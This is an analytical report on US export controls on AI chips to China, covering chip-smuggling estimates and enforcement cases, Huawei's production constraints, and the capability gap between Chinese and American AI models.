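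Average prices help show what kind of servers China is importing. Those from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged between $350,000 and $450,000 each, and the average rose sharply in 2026. An ordinary server might cost $15,000, while one with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips might cost $500,000. At those prices, an average of $400,000 would mean that about four in five of the servers were AI machines. These should not contain licensed H200s, because the January 2026 rule gives those chips a realistic chance of a licence only if they ship from the United States.

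The average price cannot identify particular chips or show who received them. It also doesn't cover restricted chips that enter China by other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest single source is re-exports from the United States.

In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because smugglers have a strong reason to mislead Malaysian officials and less reason to mislead Chinese ones. Some of the gap may be innocent, since servers made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could also create one.

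Large shipments to Malaysia are weaker evidence. Taiwan's computer exports there reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $3.4 million two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. But Malaysia was building data centres quickly, and buyers were stocking up before the Diffusion Rule took effect.

Epoch AI's database of chip imports, updated in November 2026, provides a rough check on the smuggling estimates. It puts China's share of the computing power added since 2022 at about 10 per cent. If Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate is right, China's share at the end of 2025 was similar, at about 9 per cent.

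### How many chips make 1.5 gigawatts?

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China by late 2026. That is about four-fifths of the capacity OpenAI was using a year earlier. The number of chips depends on the model. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply

1,500,000 kW ÷ 1.275 kW ≈ 1.2 million H100s.

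A rack of 72 GB300s, a newer Blackwell model, draws about 135 kilowatts, or 1.875 kilowatts per chip. The same power would supply 800,000 GB300s, which together have the computing power of about 2 million H100s. If SemiAnalysis's figure includes cooling and other overheads, and these add 30 per cent, the totals fall to about 900,000 H100s or 600,000 GB300s.

| Estimate | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
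| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Nanos and colleagues | Through late 2026 | Over 1.5 GW, or roughly 0.9 to 2 million H100-equivalents |

Part of the difference comes from the extra year. Epoch AI's median corresponds to about 466,000 chips, which would draw 0.6 to 0.9 gigawatts. To reach 1.5 gigawatts, smugglers would have had to move about as many chips in 2026 as in all previous years combined.

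Public data support only part of SemiAnalysis's total. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026 statistics. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would buy 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis bases the rest on private sources and sells the details to subscribers, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, and it rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money, with Megaspeed's Malaysian business as security. When New York Times reporters visited Megaspeed's Singapore office, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were in China. C4ADS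 describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. If a Chinese company controls Megaspeed, its chip purchases would have needed licences from the start.

American officials also suspect that some of the chips went to China. Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the government's request in late 2025 and found about 86,000 chips, but could not find the other 50,000. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but did not publish a count. Grunewald writes that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

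The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement published by the Department of Justice (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents then inspected the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive.

What happened next is disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that the department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators. The Justice Department later took over the criminal case. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) quotes Commerce as saying it acted "strictly by the book", and found no public charges as of 1 December.

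When Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed in November 2026, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not find that any diversion had taken place. Export law allows the department to blacklist a company for the risk alone, while prosecutors would have to prove much more.

### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

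In the largest American case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers, with around 80,000 chips, to an intermediary that passed many of them on to China. The intermediary was reportedly a company in Bangkok. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of power, a large part of Thailand's total data-centre capacity, so checking the customer's power supply could have raised suspicion without a physical inspection.

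| Case | Alleged quantity | Legal state |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | About 80,000 chips | US prosecutors charged a co-founder in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips, disputed | US criminal investigation; no public charges by 1 December 2026 |
| Aperia and a related defendant | About 15,600 chips | Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025; Aperia's chief executive has pleaded not guilty |
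| Hao Global | 1,776 chips | Plea deal in the United States |

In 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that chips were being diverted and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the opposite (Quartz). On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. This was the first time he had acknowledged it, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

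*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. He believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He said Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because inspectors thought Megaspeed did not want them to look inside some of the boxes, but he still believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Senators also questioned him about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He denied giving her confidential information.

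Much therefore depends on what Nvidia knew. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what warnings it had received (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman).

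On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Huang or Nvidia. He called the company a cooperative partner "as of today" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia 'because of who they are', not crimes*). On the same programme, the chairman of the House committee on China called Huang's testimony "not credible". Blanche said the department was still investigating companies that dealt with Nvidia, including Megaspeed, and that brokers had lied and falsified records to get servers into China. Reuters had reported that Megaspeed's records showed $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware deals, almost three times the value of its known imports.

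### Enforcement capacity

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has fewer than 600 staff to police exports of everything from chips to aircraft parts. Its budget was $191 million in 2024 and about $235 million in 2026, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Inspections abroad also need the host government's agreement, and inspectors see only what is in the building that day.

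The Department of Justice says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under President Trump. It also claims that penalties in export control cases have increased eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but gives no totals. The disk-drive maker Seagate alone agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that would be over $5 billion, so the comparison probably covers only some penalties.

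Fines may not deter smugglers. The maximum civil penalty is generally twice the value of the transaction, and Epoch AI suggests that banned chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Even if the government always imposed the maximum, a smuggler's chance of being fined would have to be 25 to 50 per cent for the expected fine to cancel out the profit. The real chance is probably lower, because Epoch AI estimates that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and that includes cases known only from the press. A shell company may also have no money left to pay a fine. Prison sentences of up to 20 years are a stronger deterrent, but only for people American authorities can arrest.

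Singapore and Malaysia can use their own laws to act where American agents cannot. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' export controls, so it charged the three men in the Aperia case with deceiving the suppliers about where $390 million of servers would end up. In March 2025 Washington asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received, and Malaysia set up a task force, according to Fortune (2025). That July Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. This gives its customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment, but they still have to recognise a false declaration.

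### A porous control or a costly one?

Supporters of tight controls see the leaks as a reason to enforce the rules properly. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, listed smuggling, intermediaries and remote access as ways around the controls and said the door "must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's transcript. They can also argue that Chinese companies would not pay smugglers' prices if Huawei's chips were good enough. Supporters of chip sales can reply that if Chinese companies will get the chips anyway, Washington may as well license the trade, learn who the buyers are and take a share of the revenue.

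Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, forecasts that the United States will have six times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese companies can use. The ratio would rise to twelve if Washington stopped smuggling and unregulated rental and withdrew the H200 licences. Assuming the American total stayed the same, those three sources would therefore supply about half of the compute available to Chinese companies.

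Rhodium also considers a more commercial policy, under which Chinese companies would rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. Under this policy, the ratio would fall from a peak of seven in 2027 to five or three by 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. Washington would have to prevent chip smuggling under this policy too, since a company with cheap smuggled chips has little reason to rent computing power that American officials can monitor.

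Prices in China are one way to judge how well the controls work. If smuggling were easy, competition between smugglers would keep the price of a banned server close to the price elsewhere. H200 server prices on the mainland tripled within a year, which suggests that the control is expensive to evade, although Beijing's own restrictions and the worldwide memory shortage also raise the price. Comparing the gap between Chinese and foreign prices before and after a major enforcement action, such as the Supermicro charges or the November 2026 rule, would be more informative.

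Random inspections would directly measure the share of chips that go missing. Almost all known cases began with a suspicion, so they reveal little about that share. BIS could choose 400 serial numbers at random from Nvidia's sales in Southeast Asia and ask the host governments to help find the chips. If 20 were missing, the true rate would probably be between 3 and 7 per cent, a far narrower range than any current estimate offers. To measure rentals, governments would need cloud companies to report how many chip-hours they sell to customers with Chinese parent companies. The companies already need to know this roughly under the November rule, to tell whether they have passed the licensing threshold.

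## Whether the controls hold back or speed up Chinese chipmaking

China will have less need of smuggled or rented chips if Huawei and its Chinese competitors can make enough of their own. American controls both help and hinder them. A ban on selling Nvidia chips to China protects Huawei from its strongest competitor, which should help Chinese chip designers grow. Restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory limit the number and quality of chips those designers can get made. People who say the controls work and people who say they backfire are often talking about different controls.

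### Machines and memory

SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, never let ASML deliver it. SMIC therefore makes its best chips on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The most capable of these are immersion machines, which sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Even these cannot print fine enough features for a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern into several and prints them one after another. Each pass takes machine time, and a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin.

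The October 2022 rules restricted exports of American tools to advanced chip plants in China. Japan added licence requirements for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines that September. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) complain in the SemiAnalysis study *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that allied governments often match American controls six months late or never, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022, but by 2024 it was spending $7.3 billion a year on it, the fourth most of any company.

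In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rule covers any stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, including stacks made in South Korea. BIS announced it on 2 December and required full compliance by the 31st. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, which brought the Chinese stockpile to 13 million. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so those shipments could supply 875,000 chips, more than all the Ascend chips that Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

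### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American controls before their companies faced penalties, according to 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). DIGITIMES reports that it would cover every immersion machine, whatever its age. It would also stop ASML from servicing machines in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Losing that service would gradually wear down SMIC's existing plants, whereas a sales ban alone would only slow its expansion.

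China provides about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the restrictions could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch objections to the bill at a meeting on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said allies must agree on controls and that Europe's controls had no leaks.

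Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, but IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that it might be delayed. That would give Chinese plants more time to stockpile machines and parts, as Huawei's suppliers did with memory.

### From wafers to computing power

An Ascend 950 contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, each of about 400 square millimetres. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 of them. The share that work, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get larger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 per cent of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips worked, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. For a 400-square-millimetre die, the same formula gives

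0.7^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35 per cent.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's most advanced lines, for 7 nanometres and below, to process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Suppose that Huawei got a third of this capacity and that 80 per cent of its chips survived packaging. It could then make

20,000 × 12 × 140 × 0.35 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 4.7 million chips a year.

Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 96-gigabyte version of the Ascend 950DT has four HBM stacks of eight memory dies each. The main Chinese supplier, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and may reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses. Production grows during the year and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so only around 90,000 wafers can contribute to chips completed in 2026.

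Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report that 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's newest HBM works, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. If a wafer holds 530 memory dies and a quarter of them end up in working stacks, CXMT's output is

90,000 × 530 × 0.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.5 million stacks.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of these, plus everything from a smaller company, XMC, that makes a tenth as many. That comes to about 1.27 million stacks, enough for

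1.27 million ÷ 4 × 0.8 ≈ 250,000 chips.

Each Huawei chip has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, so together the chips equal about 130,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, about 180 times as many. Epoch AI's own, more detailed model gives 240,000 Huawei chips, which would put Nvidia's total computing power at nearly 200 times Huawei's.

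Memory therefore limits how many 950DTs Huawei can finish. A third of SMIC's advanced lines could supply logic dies for almost twenty times as many chips as the memory supply allows. Doubling CXMT's memory yield would double the number of finished chips, but extra wafers from SMIC would not increase it.

### What the published estimates assume

Huawei will make far more than 250,000 chips in 2026, because it has other sources of memory. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million.

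| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. The extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges raise that share to only 6 per cent. The estimate of smuggled memory is speculative because it relies on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

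Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company used only Chinese HBM. That estimate leaves out the 950PR, although its memory may well be Chinese too. Including it would raise the 2026 figure to about 2 per cent. The 950PR can process a user's prompt efficiently but is slower at generating the answer, which needs faster memory.

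Memory should become less of a constraint on Huawei as CXMT expands. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers can provide and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together make the gap in computing power nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory in 2028 and to get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. Huawei's weaker chips would then hold it back almost as much as its memory supply. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

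Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reached similar results a year earlier in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls. McGuire multiplied assumed numbers of chips by their published speeds and did not model memory.

| Estimate | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
| McGuire, median | 1 million | Under 3% |
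| McGuire, aggressive | 2 million | About 4% |

McGuire's estimates for 2027 fall to 1 and 2 per cent because he expected Nvidia's chips to improve much faster than Huawei's. The agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks because both draw on SemiAnalysis for information about Chinese production.

SemiAnalysis has changed its view of the controls. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, published soon after Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) concluded that the controls were failing. By 2025 the firm was looking at how many complete AI chips Huawei could make, and it judged the controls effective. It expected CXMT to supply only enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI's later figure for chips with Chinese HBM matches that estimate. However, SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable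 for leading models, and half of Huawei's 2026 chips now use it.

*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that SMIC's factories are the immediate limit. That may be true for chips like the 950PR, which do not need HBM, and for smaller designers that compete with Huawei and phone makers for production time.

The November 2026 American rule could worsen that shortage, because Chinese designers can no longer rely on a foundry's transistor count to order advanced chips abroad. TSMC has reportedly suspended orders at 16 nanometres and below from affected Chinese customers unless they obtain American licences (Zheng Chenye, 2026, *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？*). Patel and colleagues had pointed out that SMIC could make more AI chips as long as Chinese phone companies could use TSMC. Some of the displaced phone and car chips may now compete with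 Ascend chips for SMIC's production lines.

### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Satellite images offer a check on these estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of Huawei's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much heat the computers could give off, and so how much power they could use. They excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Blurred, coloured fan blades in the images showed that the cooling in three of the remaining buildings was running.

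Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips Huawei had available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and use. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, with combined computing power equal to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent range: 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

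The three buildings have 170 megawatts of power for computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 server uses about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so Huawei needs over 60 per cent more power to match a 2022 design. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, an increase of about three-quarters in 18 months. The world's AI compute would more than quadruple in that time if it kept growing at its recent rate.

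Horinger is weaker evidence about China's total supply, because it holds only about 11 per cent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026 and China may spread its chips over more sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site, possibly used by ByteDance, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. No outside observer has seen which chips are inside the Horinger buildings.

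### A forecast for 2026

Early in 2026 Grunewald forecast that China would acquire AI chips equivalent to 320,000 Nvidia B300s that year, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Licensed H200s would make up about 60 per cent of the total and Ascends made in China 25 per cent. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad. The table converts the forecast to H100s, at 2.5 per B300.

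| Source | Forecast (H100-equivalents) | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 480,000 | At most about 120,000 |
| Ascends made in China | 200,000 | Up to 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad | 120,000 | Several hundred thousand, if SemiAnalysis is right |

The H200 figure is Nvidia's reported Chinese sales in the two quarters to October divided by an assumed price of $27,000 per chip. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the reported stock of H200s in Hong Kong, which would have cost about $16 billion at that price, but Beijing had not let those chips onto the mainland anyway.

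The forecast was therefore much too high for licensed chips and probably much too low for Huawei's. It accounted for the HBM shortage but not for how many chips Huawei could make with other memory. The total may still have been near the top of Grunewald's range or slightly above it.

### The evidence for acceleration

Chinese suppliers are earning more. In 2026, SMIC's quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, up 36 per cent from a year earlier, and its profit nearly tripled, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Its plants were running at 93.7 per cent of capacity. The extra revenue can help pay for new production lines and research, although some of it comes from higher prices rather than more chips.

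CXMT has made the most important technical progress. It now has 10 per cent of the world market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which HBM is built. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the memory used in Nvidia's H200. SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is less than three years behind by this measure. In tests, however, CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume.

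The American memory controls probably helped CXMT find customers, since Huawei could otherwise have kept buying better stacks from Samsung. Similarly, restrictions on foreign machines create a market for Chinese toolmakers such as SiCarrier, a Huawei affiliate that has raised $2.8 billion. A control on any product in the supply chain can protect the Chinese companies that make it while holding back those that need to buy it.

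EUV lithography is the hardest part to replace. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to make a difference before then.

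Huawei hopes to get around the lack of EUV by stacking two logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It has started with phone chips, partly because they are small. At a 70 per cent yield, two randomly chosen phone dies both work about half the time, whereas two 800-square-millimetre dies with the same density of defects would both work only about 1 per cent of the time. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic dies in 2028.

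Huawei has also brought forward the release of its next Ascend chips by up to nine months. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, account for the new schedule and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030. Releasing chips earlier also does not mean producing more of them, and Huawei has postponed foreign sales because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The 160,000 950DT chips that DeepSeek wants for one data centre equal half of Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output of that chip.

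Share prices after the November rule reflect both effects. Shares in Chinese AI chip designers that needed foreign foundries fell. Enflame lost 20 per cent on the day the rule took effect, and its competitor Biren lost almost 25 per cent six days later. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reports that shares in Chinese equipment, packaging and memory companies and in Huawei's suppliers then rose. The companies that gained were those that could replace foreign suppliers.

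### What China would have built without the controls

| | China can buy foreign tools and memory | China cannot buy them |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy Nvidia chips** | Chinese makers have good equipment but face strong competition | They have weak equipment and face strong competition |
| **China cannot buy Nvidia chips** | They have good equipment and a protected market | They have a protected market but cannot fill it |

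China currently faces controls on both the AI chips it can buy and the supplies its chipmakers need, though both kinds of control leak. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory, Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026 instead of 300,000. But that scenario lifts only the memory restrictions and keeps most of Nvidia's competition out of the market. With no controls at all, Huawei would have had better suppliers but would also have had to win customers from Nvidia, and it might have sold far fewer chips.

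China as a whole would have had much more computing power. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese buyers had received 20 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, that would be

23 million × 0.2 = 4.6 million H100-equivalents,

more than five times what Huawei is making. Even 10 per cent would be 2.6 times as much. China's share of Nvidia's sales might well have fallen as American companies spent more on AI, but it would have had to fall below 4 per cent for Nvidia alone to supply less than Huawei now does.

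Huawei's share of legal supply can rise simply because Nvidia sells less, which is why market share and total output give such different impressions. If Huawei produces 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia delivers 120,000, Huawei has 88 per cent of their combined sales, but the two together supply less than a quarter of the 4.6 million that Nvidia might have sold.

The argument that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking is stronger for the 2030s. The orders that Chinese suppliers have won because of the limits on Nvidia are paying for factories and software that will still exist if Washington later lifts the controls. But the restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory have slowed the industry during years when demand for AI chips was growing fastest. Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory should run out by the end of 2026, so its output in 2027 will depend much more on memory from CXMT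 and smugglers.

The best policy for Washington depends on which outcome it most wants to prevent. Selling Nvidia chips while restricting chipmaking tools and memory would do the most to hold back Chinese chipmakers, but would also give Chinese AI companies more computing power. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China would make that year. Epoch AI's later figures imply that Huawei's chips alone provided nearly as much computing power as a million H200s. The gain from exports would therefore be smaller than IFP expected, but would still roughly double China's new supply.

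## Whether more computing power gives a lead in AI

The United States withholds chips from China on the assumption that more compute produces better AI. Chinese companies legally own about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, or perhaps 9 per cent counting smuggled chips, yet their best models are only months behind the best American ones. This is partly because Chinese developers have found ways to catch up using little compute. The usual comparisons also leave out much of what American companies do with their extra compute.

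### How far behind Chinese models are

Most comparisons are between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The difference between them is a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China, because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index of test scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it counts how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached at least the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at least that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, although Amazon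 is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

Open-weight models were an average of four months behind in the first months of 2026 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. The gap was 8 points, similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap was broadly unchanged in December.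 *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks, so some of its lag may be intentional.

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and puts open models four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not. At its launch, K3.1 Pro had the second-highest score of any model on Artificial Analysis's main index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It came 13th on Agent Arena, which judges models by how real users' tasks turn out (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

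These lags all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The follower can take much longer to reach the leader's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind by the usual measure. But scaling01 expected Chinese developers to take 6.6 to 12.5 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to selected users in April.

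### What the comparisons leave out

Companies use their best models before they sell them. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public could not use a model of similar ability, Fable 5, until June, about three and a half months later. If Chinese models trail American ones by three months based on public release dates, counting from when the American company's staff first had access would roughly double that lag. The true lag is probably less than double, because Chinese companies also test models privately before releasing them.

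Test scores also don't measure how much computing power a model needs to produce an answer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which scaling01 thinks is nearly twice as many as some of the American models it beat. It also reasons less efficiently. Its developer could therefore serve fewer people with the same chips.

The two countries differ most in their number of users. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But most people who use Claude do not go through OpenRouter. All five models were also open-weight, so American cloud companies can run them on American chips,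 and their popularity is weak evidence of how many users China's own chips could serve.

### How developers with fewer chips keep up

According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. But Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show that training one good model takes only a small part of such a budget.

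| Model | Released | Training operations | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

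Moonshot trained K2.5 with about a quarter of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and got a far better model. About 1,700 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, could have completed the training in 100 days. Chinese companies legally owned the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2025, enough for hundreds of such runs.

Some of the chips that Chinese AI developers use, like the H800s that trained DeepSeek's V3, date from before export controls tightened in October 2023. These older chips make up less of the world's compute every year, so they mattered more for the Chinese models of 2024 than for those of 2026. Smuggled and rented chips, which together may make up almost half of China's AI compute, have since become more important.

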